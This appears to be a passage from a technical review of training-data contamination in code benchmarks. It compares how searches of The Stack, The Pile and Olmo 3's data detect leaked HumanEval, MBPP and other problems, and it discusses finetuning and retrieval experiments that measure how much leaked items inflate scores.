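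Edit distance and Dolos catch different copies. One MBPP solution was in The Stack with every line commented out. It scored 91 on edit distance but 0 on Dolos, because there was almost no code left for Dolos to compare.

Riddell and colleagues counted a problem as seen if some passage scored 100 on either measure:

| | The Pile | The Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 20 of 164 (12.2%) | 31 of 164 (18.9%) |
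| MBPP | 18 of 500 (3.6%) | 104 of 500 (20.8%) |

This rule is strict, but it lets in some false matches. The near-duplicate of `test_distinct` in the first section scored 93, so it would not make that problem count as seen. But an MBPP solution that counts the numbers in a list that are at least zero scored 100 against a function in The Stack that counts the values that are at most zero. Dolos apparently treats the two comparison signs as the same.

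*LessLeak-Bench* covers many more benchmarks and reports much lower figures for HumanEval and MBPP. Its researchers compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with the pretraining data of StarCoder, which come from The Stack. The comparison covered 12 million Python files, 20 million Java files and 14 million C and C++ files, for a total of 1.7 trillion pairs. MinHash flagged about 6,700 pairs with an estimated Jaccard similarity above 0.7 on 2-grams. Eight experienced programmers then labelled the pairs by hand and confirmed 1,950 as duplicates. These are some of the results:

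| Benchmark | Task | Leaked items |
|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Fix a one-line bug | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| BigCloneBench | Recognise duplicate Java code | 508 of 912 (55.7%) |
| BugsInPy | Repair bugs in Python projects | 55 of 501 (11.0%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve GitHub issues | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |
| HumanEval | Write a function | 3 of 164 (1.8%) |
| APPS | Solve contest and interview problems | 108 of 10,000 (1.1%) |
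| MBPP | Write a function | 4 of 974 (0.4%) |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve contest problems | 0 of 511 |

The researchers call leakage minimal overall, with an average of 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. These averages weight every benchmark equally, so QuixBugs, with 40 problems, counts as much as APPS, with 10,000. The Python average also includes an error, because the paper gives the share for APPS as 10.8% when 108 of 10,000 is 1.08%. With that figure corrected and QuixBugs left out, the Python average is about 1.8%.

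However, the search was badly suited to short solutions. Riddell and colleagues found 31 HumanEval solutions and 104 MBPP solutions in The Stack. This search found only 3 and 4, even though it covered nearly twice as many MBPP problems, probably because MinHash compared whole files. With these settings, a verbatim copy of a 40-token solution falls below the limit of 0.7 once the rest of the file adds 17 other 2-grams, perhaps two lines of code. The low figures therefore apply mainly to benchmark items that fill most of a file. The zero for LiveCodeBench is more believable, because The Stack's code dates from 2022 or earlier and LiveCodeBench's problems are newer.

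*LessLeak-Bench* is more useful for tracing where the copies came from. All of QuixBugs leaked because the repositories included a copy of the benchmark. Nearly all the BigCloneBench matches came from a single Java repository. Of the 20 repositories with the most duplicates, eight had a form of "LeetCode" in their names, after the website that many benchmarks take problems from. *LessLeak-Bench* recommends that developers filter repositories by name. This takes very little computation and would have removed QuixBugs entirely, but it also removes many correct solutions to ordinary exercises.

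Yang, Chiang and colleagues looked for reworded problems as well as copies. They used an embedding model to find the training items closest to each benchmark problem and a language model to compare them. In samples of public pretraining data, they found matches for 8% to 18% of HumanEval, depending on the corpus. The finetuning set CodeAlpaca had matches for a similar share, 12.8%, or 21 problems. But CodeAlpaca has only about 20,000 examples, so benchmark material is much denser in it than in a pretraining corpus with a few dozen matches among millions of files.

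### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched data from every stage of Olmo 3's training:

| Dataset | Use | Size | Part searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | General pretraining | 6 TB | 1% sample |
| Dolmino | Pretraining on higher-quality text | 250 GB | 1% sample |
| Dolci SFT | Finetuning on 2 million prompts with answers | 3.08 GB | all |
| Dolci DPO | Finetuning on 260,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer | 811 MB | all |
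| Dolci RL | Reinforcement learning on 169,000 prompts | 483 MB | all |

They put the total at about 260 GB and roughly 350 million passages, although the parts in the table add up to only about 67 GB. They compared the passages with 257 MBPP problems, from a cleaned version of the test set, and 468 Codeforces problems. For each problem, an LLM judge read up to 100 of the closest passages from each dataset.

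The judge found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. In a second run on MBPP, the judge checked 100 passages drawn at random from the closest 0.1% of each dataset, instead of the 100 closest. It still found duplicates for all but one of the problems (99.6%), so the MBPP result does not depend on a few unusually close matches.

The researchers ran the same search for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that test reasoning. The closest passages had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found no duplicates when they read them. This makes the MBPP figure more credible, because a method that matched everything would have matched MuSR too.

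All five datasets contained duplicates of MBPP problems. Duplicates of Codeforces problems also appeared at every stage and were especially common in Dolma 3, Dolci SFT and Dolci DPO. Spiesberger and colleagues give the breakdown by stage only as a chart, and the stages are hard to compare precisely because the search covered all of the finetuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data. That sample would miss a Codeforces problem 99% of the time if Dolma 3 contained one duplicate of it, and 37% of the time if it contained 100 scattered duplicates. The true share of covered Codeforces problems is therefore probably well above 76%.

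Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 of the duplicate pairs by type:

| Form of duplicate | MBPP | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 2.2% | 15.3% |
| Reworded in the same language | 19.3% | 9.9% |
| In another programming language | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| In another natural language | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Opposite question, same logic | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| More general problem | 22.6% | 8.0% |
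| Different problem, same algorithm | 42.9% | 63.2% |

Even a match in the top row can contain a wrong solution. In one Codeforces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. Alice may only eat a cake tastier than all those she has already eaten, and Bob tries to make her run out of choices. Dolci SFT contains the same game, with the same limits on the input, and the judge labelled the pair an exact match. But the program in the training answer is wrong. For five cakes with tastiness 1 to 5, it returns 2, while the explanation below it correctly gives 3. The program also has Bob choose the moves that are best for Alice. A model trained on this example would learn to recognise the problem but would learn a bad solution to it.

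In the same study, the judge accepted 40% of the MBPP candidates from the closest 0.1% of training examples, which implies that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. This rate seems too high for pretraining data. Across all 350 million passages, it would mean about 140,000 duplicates of each problem in a 1% sample, which is hard to believe except for the most common exercises. The judge checked the same number of candidates from each dataset, so the three finetuning sets, which probably contain far more programming exercises per passage, account for most of the average. For Dolci SFT alone, the rate would mean 800 duplicates of each problem among 2 million examples.

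### Why the figures differ so much

| Search | Corpus | What counts as a match | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LessLeak-Bench* | StarCoder's data | A similar whole file, confirmed by hand | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Pile | A passage with a perfect score | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Stack | A passage with a perfect score | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Public pretraining sets | A copy or rewording, according to a language model | 8–18% | – |
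| Spiesberger and colleagues | Olmo 3's data | A task whose solution also solves the problem | – | 100% |

The definition of a duplicate probably has the largest effect on how much contamination a search finds. When Riddell and colleagues lowered the required similarity score from 100 to anything above 90, the share of HumanEval problems with a match in The Stack rose from 18.9% to 39.6%. With a score above 80, it was 63.4%.

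Spiesberger and colleagues count much more than copies as duplicates. If they had accepted only the first four forms in their table, which cover restatements, paraphrases and translations, they would have kept about 30% of their MBPP pairs and 27% of their Codeforces pairs. Most MBPP problems would probably still have at least one duplicate, because the search found dozens for a typical problem. It found only a few for a typical Codeforces problem, so the share of Codeforces problems with a duplicate would probably fall far below 76%.

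Some of the broader matches are open to dispute. One Codeforces problem gives a list containing each number from 1 to n once, and asks how many pairs of entries have a product divisible by the product of their positions. An example in Dolci SFT asks the same about a list of any positive integers. The judge accepted this as a match because the training problem is more general. But the Codeforces list can have 500,000 entries, and the training example's list at most 100,000. A program that is fast enough for the shorter list may exceed the time limit on the longer one, and finding a faster method can be the main difficulty of a contest problem.

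Reading more matches per problem matters most when duplicates are rare. If the judge had read only the closest match for each problem, it would have found duplicates for about 90% of MBPP but only 28.4% of Codeforces. Reading 100 matches raised the Codeforces figure to 75.9%, and reading more would probably raise it further. Checking only the closest match would therefore make most Codeforces problems look clean.

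The Pile came out in 2020, before HumanEval and MBPP existed, so the matches that Riddell and colleagues found in it cannot be copies of the benchmarks. They must be false matches or older code that already solved the same task. The Stack includes GitHub code up to 2022, so it can also contain real copies. Of the 20 HumanEval problems with a match in The Pile, 16 also have one in The Stack, so older code could explain about half of the 31 HumanEval matches in The Stack. For MBPP, only 2 problems have a match in both. The other 102 MBPP matches in The Stack are more likely to be copies, although they could also come from older projects that The Pile did not include.

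A developer can filter out copies of a published benchmark by searching for its text or repository name, but nobody can keep a new benchmark free of tasks that programmers have been solving for years. Only the people who write the benchmark can reduce the number of such tasks, by searching existing code before they publish.

### Higher pass rates on seen problems

Models do better on benchmark problems that a search finds in their training data, which is consistent with leaked problems inflating scores. StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match in The Stack and 33.8% of the other 396. *LessLeak-Bench* reports a similar gap for APPS, where StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of the leaked problems and 0.9% of the rest on its first attempt.

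Leakage does not necessarily explain why a model scores higher on problems in its training data, because easy problems are more likely to be there. The best available check is still Riddell and colleagues' comparison with models trained on The Pile. One of those models, CodeGen-NL-16B, solved 19.6% of MBPP overall but only 11.5% of the 104 problems that StarCoderBase had seen. This is good evidence that something in The Stack helped StarCoderBase solve them.

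Matching solutions need not explain the difference between The Stack and The Pile on the 104 problems. A corpus that contains one program for a task usually contains many related ones, including variants, tutorials and exercises that need the same method. The Stack may cover this kind of problem well and The Pile badly. Much of this related material would count as contamination under the broad definition that Spiesberger and colleagues use, while a narrow definition would treat learning from it as ordinary learning. The comparison cannot separate such learning from the effect of matching solutions.

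If copies were the cause, closer matches should also help more. The HumanEval results of Riddell and colleagues allow a rough test. Their percentages for StarCoderBase-15.5B at each cut-off translate into these counts:

| Score of the best match in The Stack | Problems | Solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 20 | 65% |
| Above 90 but below 100 | 34 | 15 | 44% |
| Above 80, up to 90 | 39 | 3 | 8% |
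| 80 or below | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The top two rows fit the idea that closer copies help more, but the bottom two do not. The model did worst on problems with a fairly close match and better on problems with no close match. The groups are small, so a few more passes or failures would change the percentages. Still, the pattern suggests that other differences between the problems, such as difficulty, affect the pass rates at least as much as the lower similarity scores do.

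The reported pass rate on leaked APPS problems was 4.9 times as high as on the others, but the evidence is much weaker than that ratio suggests. There were at most 108 leaked problems, so a 4.4% pass rate means that fewer than five were solved. Two or three lucky solutions could account for most of the difference.

Riddell and colleagues also found problems that StarCoderBase failed even though The Stack contained ten or more programs similar to the solution. One asks for the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on, down to the last positive term. The reference solution is a short recursive function, but the model wrote a loop that adds up all the numbers below n. Another asks for the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution simply returns n − 1. Riddell and colleagues suggest that such a short program is hard to associate with any particular description. Their search compares only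 code, so it can count a problem as seen even if its wording never appeared in the training data. The model then still has to work out what the question means, which was the harder part of the first example.

When a model's score rises right after it trains on exact copies of benchmark problems, the copies may not explain the whole rise. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after supervised finetuning, 28.4% after training on pairs of answers and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found copies of the puzzles only in the reinforcement learning data, and they think these probably caused the final 4.5-point rise. But the score had already risen 10.4 points in the previous stage, where they found no copies, so some of the final rise could also be ordinary improvement.

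Every MBPP problem has a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, so researchers cannot compare seen with unseen problems. To measure the effect of the duplicates, they have to control which ones a model trains on by adding duplicates of only some problems to a finetuning set.

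## Experiments that finetune on leaked problems

When researchers plant duplicates in the training data themselves, they know which problems a model has met and can measure how much that helped. They split a benchmark into two halves and write or copy duplicates of the problems in one half. They finetune a model on those duplicates, then test it on the original problems from both halves, seen and unseen. They also test it on a control benchmark, a related set of problems for which they planted nothing. Comparing these scores with those from before the finetuning gives some idea of what the model learned:

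| Seen problems | Unseen problems | Control benchmark | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model memorised the planted problems |
| Higher | Higher | Unchanged | The model learned something specific to this benchmark, such as its format or usual tricks |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | The model learned a broader skill, or the control shares many tasks with the benchmark |

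Spiesberger and colleagues call the middle pattern shallow generalisation, where the gain extends to problems that were not planted in the finetuning data, but only within the same benchmark. This pattern is hard to recognise if the control is so difficult that the model would score badly on it anyway. Finetuning on almost any material can also change a score, for instance by teaching the model an answer format, so the best comparison is a second model finetuned on the same amount of unrelated material.

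### Training on reworded test problems

The best-known early experiment had no unseen half. Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the HumanEval problems with other names, coding styles and implementations, and repeat the rewriting until an overlap search no longer flagged the result. They also translated the problems into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. They then finetuned two sizes of CodeLlama, Meta's open coding model, on these versions and tested them on the original problems:

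| Finetuning data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Translations into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translations into all five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Reworded Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4, then the strongest model, scored 67.0%. The 13B model beat it after training on data that a 10-gram search would not have flagged. It still failed about 31 problems after training on a reworded solution to each, so it had not simply stored the answers. The gain from training on C shows that a solution in one programming language can help a model solve the same problem in another. The larger gain from five languages is harder to interpret, because that set also contains five versions of each problem.

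Two later experiments reversed the order, training on the original problems and testing on altered ones. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) leaked 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a benchmark into the finetuning data. The pass rate rose with the leaked share on the original problems but not on the altered versions. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B for 20 passes over CRUXEval, a benchmark on predicting the behavior of short Python functions. The model did worse on altered versions than on the originals, and with one kind of alteration the finetuning had almost no effect. So a model trained on exact copies may depend on their form, even though a model trained on rewordings can still solve the originals.

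More leakage does not always raise the score. In the first of these experiments, leaking 25% of the benchmark lowered the pass rate below the original model's. The researchers suspect that the model had already overfitted to the benchmark and that a small amount of additional leaked data disturbed what it had learned. A model can also fail a problem it has just trained on, as DeepSeek-Coder did in *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026), which leaked problems to test a detector.

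### Removing similar exercises and retraining

The opposite experiment removes suspicious material and retrains the model. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this with phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters. Finetuning on 879,500 Python exercises written by GPT-3.5 had raised its HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%, and a reader could reasonably suspect that some exercises were altered versions of HumanEval problems. A 13-gram search flagged four problems, but all were false matches.

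They therefore removed every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem in both its embedding and its syntax tree. Requiring the closest syntax-tree match removed 42,500 exercises, and allowing the loosest removed 354,000, or 40% of the set. After each removal they finetuned the model again and scored the problems that had a similar exercise in the original set separately from those that had none. They also compared scores with StarCoder, which had not trained on these exercises, to check whether one group of problems was easier than the other.

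| Exercises removed | HumanEval problems | Original phi-1 | Retrained phi-1 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,500 | 71 with a similar exercise | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 42,500 | 93 without | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| 42,500 | All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| 354,000 | 116 with a similar exercise | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 354,000 | 48 without | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| 354,000 | All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

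Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain phi-1's score, since the retrained model still beats StarCoder. The margin is only 3.6 points, or six problems, so the better argument for their view is that about three quarters of the gain from finetuning remained after they removed 40% of the exercises.

The split scores are less favourable to phi-1. StarCoder also did much better on the problems with a similar exercise, so those problems were easier. But the original phi-1 beat StarCoder by 24 points on the 71 similar problems and was slightly behind it on the other 93, so its whole lead came from problems that resembled its exercises. After the smaller removal, phi-1 solved five fewer of the similar problems and five more of the others, which left its total unchanged.

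"Textbooks Are All You Need" also reports results on 50 unusual problems. A separate team wrote them without access to the finetuning exercises, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Finetuning raised phi-1's grade from 37% to 52%, which suggests that the exercises taught it something general. However, StarCoder's grade was 51%, so phi-1 led by one point, compared with about 17 on HumanEval. Grades and pass rates are different scales, but a one-point lead does not support the paper's claim that phi-1 scored significantly higher.

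Code-Feedback, a public finetuning set, showed a clearer sign of contamination. When Wang and colleagues filtered out 3.4% of its examples, the model they trained on the rest scored 7.3% lower on HumanEval but slightly higher on LiveCodeBench. If the HumanEval score had fallen because good training material was removed, the LiveCodeBench score should have dropped too.

Both experiments depend on the search used to choose what to delete, which may have missed some duplicates. Gunasekar and colleagues also pruned only the finetuning exercises, so phi-1 could still have learned similar tasks from its pretraining data, which included textbooks written by GPT-3.5.

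### Planting duplicates of MBPP

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the full design on MBPP with the 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct. They planted duplicates of 210 problems and left the other half alone. To make semantic duplicates, Claude Opus 4.5 paraphrased each description five times and wrote five new Python solutions, which had to pass MBPP's tests and differ enough from the earlier ones. Claude also wrote out the reasoning for each answer, and Olmo trained on the questions together with that reasoning. HumanEval was the control. The table gives pass rates with standard errors:

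| Finetuning data | Seen MBPP problems | Unseen MBPP problems | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% ± 3.4 | 55.3% ± 3.9 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% ± 3.3 | 48.8% ± 3.5 | 49.2% ± 3.9 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% ± 3.4 | 53.6% ± 3.4 | 67.0% ± 3.7 |
| Similar items that are not duplicates | – | 48.8% ± 3.5 | 53.1% ± 3.9 |

Exact duplicates mostly improved the model's scores on the planted problems. Semantic duplicates improved those scores less, but the gain on the unseen half was almost as large as on the planted problems, and the gain on HumanEval was larger still. A developer who only compared scores on seen and unseen problems would therefore miss most of the effect of semantic duplicates.

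Some of these differences could be due to chance. If two scores are independent and each has a standard error of 3.4 points, their difference has a standard error of about 4.8 points. The 16.6-point gain from exact duplicates is 3.5 times its standard error, the 11.7-point gain on HumanEval is 2.2 times, and the 7.2-point gain on unseen MBPP problems is only 1.5 times. The true uncertainty is somewhat smaller because the same problems were tested before and after finetuning. The table also gives no separate starting score for the seen half, so the gain on it is reliable only if the two halves were equally hard.

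The weak result for similar items suggests that sharing a topic with the benchmark is not enough. But Olmo 3 had already trained on those items, which came from its own finetuning data, while the semantic duplicates were new text with Claude's reasoning attached. Either difference could explain part of the gap between the two rows.

### Shallow generalisation on MuSR

The clearest case of shallow generalisation comes from outside programming. Spiesberger and colleagues repeated the experiment on MuSR's murder mysteries, planting duplicates of 125 stories. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to between 85% and 88% on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. It stayed at about 28% on the control, another set of detective stories. This makes sense because every MuSR mystery is generated from a logic tree that sets out each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, so a model that learns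 to work through one tree can work through the others. The control is weak, though, because guessing gives about 24% on it.

Much of the gain probably comes from imitating the teacher. In a shorter run on exact duplicates, Olmo reached 87.1% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning and 82.5% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did, a little below the teachers' own scores of 91.6% and 84.0%.

The pattern does not hold for every benchmark. On ZebraLogic's puzzles, finetuning on exact duplicates raised accuracy by 11.5 points on seen items and 6.5 on unseen ones, while finetuning on semantic duplicates barely helped. Finetuning on one heavily altered version lowered accuracy by almost nine points on both seen and unseen items.

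A finetuning set made up entirely of duplicates is unrealistic, so they also tried a smaller dose on MuSR. They took 10,000 ordinary finetuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. This matches the rate they had estimated for MBPP, 4 in 10,000 for each problem. After ten passes over the data, the scores were:

| Model | Test half | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
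|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen problems by 10 to 11 points in all three models, even when 95% of the training set was ordinary data. For Olmo, part of this gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse, falling from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. After five passes, the duplicates had made no difference on unseen problems.

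This experiment has a proper clean condition, because the search of Olmo 3's data found no duplicates of MuSR. For the same reason, the amount of contamination is not realistic for MuSR. It is based on an estimate for MBPP that is probably too high for pretraining data, and planting duplicates of all 125 mysteries at once devotes 5% of the finetuning set to one benchmark. The size of the gain does not carry over to code either. In the undiluted experiments, semantic duplicates raised scores on the unseen half by about 20 points on MuSR but only 7 on MBPP.

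### Where leaked code did not raise scores

Training on a leaked solution may not help a model if the solution isn't paired with its problem. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence* with four scenarios: only the input of a test item leaks, only the output leaks, both leak separately, or both leak as a pair. For code generation, the input is the description and the output is the program. They also tested translating between programming languages and writing short summaries of code.

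The researchers pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch on 160,000 Java or 250,000 Python functions, once with leaked test items and once without, then finetuned both on up to 100,000 examples of the task for 50 passes. They could not retrain the larger models, LLaMA 33B and StarCoder, so they collected 100 items per task that used code from those models' training data, and made a control set by renaming variables and functions.

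| What leaked | Small models after finetuning | LLaMA and StarCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Output only | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Both, in separate places | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Both, as a pair | No significant effect | Scores 4–17% higher |

The null result for paired leaks in small models surprised them, so they tested GPT-2 again without the finetuning. This time the leak raised its score for generating Python from 4.0 to 7.2 out of 100. The advantage remained after a few passes over 500 finetuning examples but faded as they added passes. They infer that heavy finetuning on a task can mask what a model memorised in pretraining. These results do not conflict with the experiments on HumanEval, MBPP and MuSR, because there the duplicates were in the finetuning data, which the models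 trained on last before the test.

The null results for LLaMA and StarCoder are less convincing. Each control item differs from a leaked one in about a fifth to a quarter of its words but keeps the same logic. A model that had learned the solution would therefore do well on both sets, and the comparison would show no effect. The scores could also miss learning, because Yang, Lin and colleagues never ran the programs. They used BLEU and METEOR, which measure how closely an output's wording matches a reference text, so a model that had learned an algorithm and wrote a correct program in its own style would score poorly.

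They conclude that developers need not spend effort removing code that overlaps with only half of a benchmark item. That conclusion is too strong for code generation. StarCoderBase's pass rate on MBPP jumps for problems with a matching solution in The Stack, and the search that found these matches looked only for solutions, so some of them may have had no description of the problem nearby.

### Contamination or ordinary learning

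Spiesberger and colleagues' HumanEval result does not fit their definition of shallow generalisation, because the control rose too, but contamination could still explain it. MBPP and HumanEval both consist largely of short Python exercises on lists, strings and numbers, and 210 MBPP problems in several wordings may well include semantic duplicates of HumanEval problems. The model would then, in effect, have been finetuned on part of HumanEval, and the rise would be weak evidence that it had become a better programmer. Counting the tasks that the two benchmarks share would show how much of the rise this could explain.

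The gain could also come from ordinary learning, since the model practised on a couple of hundred small programming tasks with a strong teacher's explanations. This fits the results somewhat better, because copying should help most on the copied problems, yet scores rose more on HumanEval than on those problems. Training on the phi-1 exercises similarly improved answers to problems that could not have leaked. An experiment could settle this by having Claude write the same number of new exercises in the same format, none duplicating a problem in either benchmark. If finetuning on these raised scores as much, the duplicates would not be the cause.

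There is no sharp boundary between contamination and generalization. Yang, Chiang and colleagues put "generalize" in quotation marks in the blog post about their 13B model, because the model recognized the problems despite the rewording, yet nobody would conclude that it was as good as GPT-4. Their paper has a case that is harder to classify, from a benchmark of school mathematics. One problem asks for the combined ages of Emil's father and brother, and a training problem asks the same about Alex and Allison with different numbers. They suspect that a model trained on such pairs learns the pattern and does badly outside it, but they leave open whether this is contamination.

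Spiesberger and colleagues consider an objection to their whole project, which is that developers may no longer need models that can handle unfamiliar problems if training can cover every common task. A score on common tasks would then measure exactly what users get. The researchers accept that covering common tasks may be a reasonable goal, but reply that developers should say when they are pursuing it, and that filling the gaps between known examples may be a different skill from solving new problems.

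If a model has trained on problems similar to those in HumanEval, its score is still mostly useful to someone who needs short Python functions. The score misleads someone who uses it to judge whether the model can maintain a large project, unless the gain extends to that work too. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers publish a control score beside every benchmark score. To show whether the gain extends to other kinds of work, the control has to be fairly different from the benchmark, as LiveCodeBench was for Wang and colleagues.

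### Small and already contaminated models

The largest model finetuned on planted coding problems in these experiments had 13 billion parameters. The effect may depend on model size, since finetuning on reworded Python problems raised the score of CodeLlama 13B by 45 points and that of the 7B version by 35. These experiments therefore cannot establish how large the effect is in the largest current models.

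Spiesberger and colleagues ran the MBPP experiment with LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes less compute and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices A and B and uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin side is 16, as in their runs, A and B have about 131,000 weights in total, compared with 16.8 million in W. The researchers argue that LoRA limits every condition equally, so comparisons between conditions still hold. But having so few trainable weights may hinder memorizing individual answers more than learning a general habit, so full finetuning could produce a larger gap between seen and unseen problems.

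Most of the models had also been exposed to the benchmarks before the experiments began. Olmo 3's training data contain a semantic duplicate of every MBPP problem, so the "unseen" half of MBPP was free only of newly planted duplicates, and the model's starting score of 46.4% may already be inflated. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding more duplicates, which is probably smaller than the effect of the first ones. Newer models may be even worse starting points. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), MiMo-V2.5-Base answers HumanEval problem 66 and then, unprompted, writes out problem 67. Only RoBERTa and GPT-2, which Yang, Lin and colleagues trained from scratch, were documented as uncontaminated at the start, and each has about 1% as many parameters as CodeLlama 13B.

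## Experiments with and without the answer in the retrieval library

Most models in the finetuning experiments had already been exposed to the benchmarks. Retrieval experiments control for such exposure by running the same model with and without the answer in the library. Anything the model memorised in training is present in both runs, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between their results.

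### Where an answer can enter

A retrieval-augmented system solves a problem in five stages, and a solution can get in at any of them:

| Stage | What happens | How the answer can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Index | A program cuts the library into passages and stores the words or vector of each | A passage contains the reference solution, a rewording of it, or code from a later version of the project |
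| Query | The system searches with the problem description | The description names the file or commit that solved the problem |
| Ranking | A search method scores the passages | A search model trained on the benchmark's own problems and solutions |
| Prompt | The best passages go in front of the problem | Code elsewhere in the project calls or tests the missing function |
| Generation | The language model writes the program | The weights already hold the solution |

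A single copy among millions of documents can be enough to contaminate a library, because the search step exists to find the document that best matches the problem. BM25, the usual formula for keyword search, shows why. The score of a document d for a query q is

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × |d| / L)),

summed over the words w of the query. Here f is the number of times w occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length, L is the average length, and IDF(w) is larger for words that few documents contain. With the common settings k = 1.2 and b = 0.75, repeating a word soon stops helping, since one word can never contribute more than 2.2 × IDF(w). A document therefore scores highest by containing many of the query's rare words, and a copy of the problem contains all of them.

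### A library that contains the answers

The answer documents that Wang and colleagues put in their library match the queries almost word for word. In one HumanEval problem, for example, the task is to return the decimal part of a positive number. The query is the function's header, a short description and an example. The matching document repeats all of this and adds one line, `return number % 1.0`.

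BM25, a keyword search method, was far better at finding a benchmark's answers than at finding the documentation a programmer would look up. It ranked the right document first for all 164 HumanEval problems. On MBPP it scored 98.6 out of 100 on NDCG@10, which gives full marks when the right document comes first, 63% when it comes second and 50% when it comes third. On the data-science benchmark DS-1000, where the right document was a page of library documentation instead of a solution, it scored only 5.2.

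StarCoder2-7B, an open coding model, passed 52 HumanEval problems (31.7%) without retrieval and 160 (97.6%) when BM25 searched the solutions. When Wang and colleagues excluded the answers, it passed 72 (43.9%). So 88 of the 108 extra problems depended on having the answer in the library. They also tried the other parts of the library one at a time, and a search with OpenAI's embeddings in place of BM25:

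| Documents in the prompt | StarCoder2-7B, BM25 | StarCoder2-7B, embeddings | GPT-4o, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 31.7% | 75.6% |
| Solutions, including the answer | 97.6% | 97.6% | 94.5% |
| Solutions, without the answer | 43.9% | 39.0% | – |
| Tutorials | 27.4% | 29.3% | 90.2% |
| Library documentation | 29.3% | 24.4% | 90.9% |
| Stack Overflow posts | 32.9% | 36.0% | 91.5% |
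| GitHub files | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.8% |
| Best match from each of the five sources | 97.6% | 97.6% | 95.1% |

Wang and colleagues call the result in the last row surprising and suggest that the models can pick out the most useful content from a mixture. That content was the answer itself, so the result is not evidence that a model can combine several documents.

Removing the solutions from the library does not remove all contamination. Wang and colleagues read the tutorials and posts that the search returned and found that many covered the same programming problem as the HumanEval item, with code and an explanation. These documents raised StarCoder2's pass rate by at most 4.3 points, which might suggest that they revealed little about the solutions.

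However, a small gain from retrieval is weak evidence that a library is clean, because some models make poor use of an answer they are given. Command-R, which Cohere tuned for retrieval, passed 43.3% of HumanEval without retrieval and only 51.2% with the correct solution in the prompt. Extra text can also lower the score. When the prompt contained whole GitHub files, the HumanEval pass rate fell to 3.7%. The gain from a leaked answer and the loss from distracting text can cancel out, so an evaluator measuring leakage should compare the full library with a cleaned one of similar size, as well as with no retrieval.

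GIST-large, an embedding model, also ranked the right document first for every HumanEval problem, but StarCoder2 passed only 67.1% of the problems with its results, 30 percentage points lower than with BM25's. The most likely cause is the other retrieved documents in the prompt, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Gains without a leaked answer

GPT-4o passed 124 HumanEval problems without retrieval and 149 with only library documentation in the prompt. The documentation describes functions in Python packages and is unrelated to HumanEval, so not every gain from retrieval is leakage. Documentation can still contain an answer, but looking up a function there is a normal way to use the language. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and Python's manual describes `math.gcd`, which computes it.

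The documentation itself probably explains only part of GPT-4o's gain. Every source raised its pass rate, by 9 to 16 points, although Wang and colleagues found that documentation and GitHub files seldom had anything relevant to HumanEval. Of the other four strong models they tested, three did worse with documentation:

| Model | No retrieval | Library documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.6% | 90.9% |
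| Claude 3 Sonnet | 65.9% | 68.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 74.4% | 71.3% |
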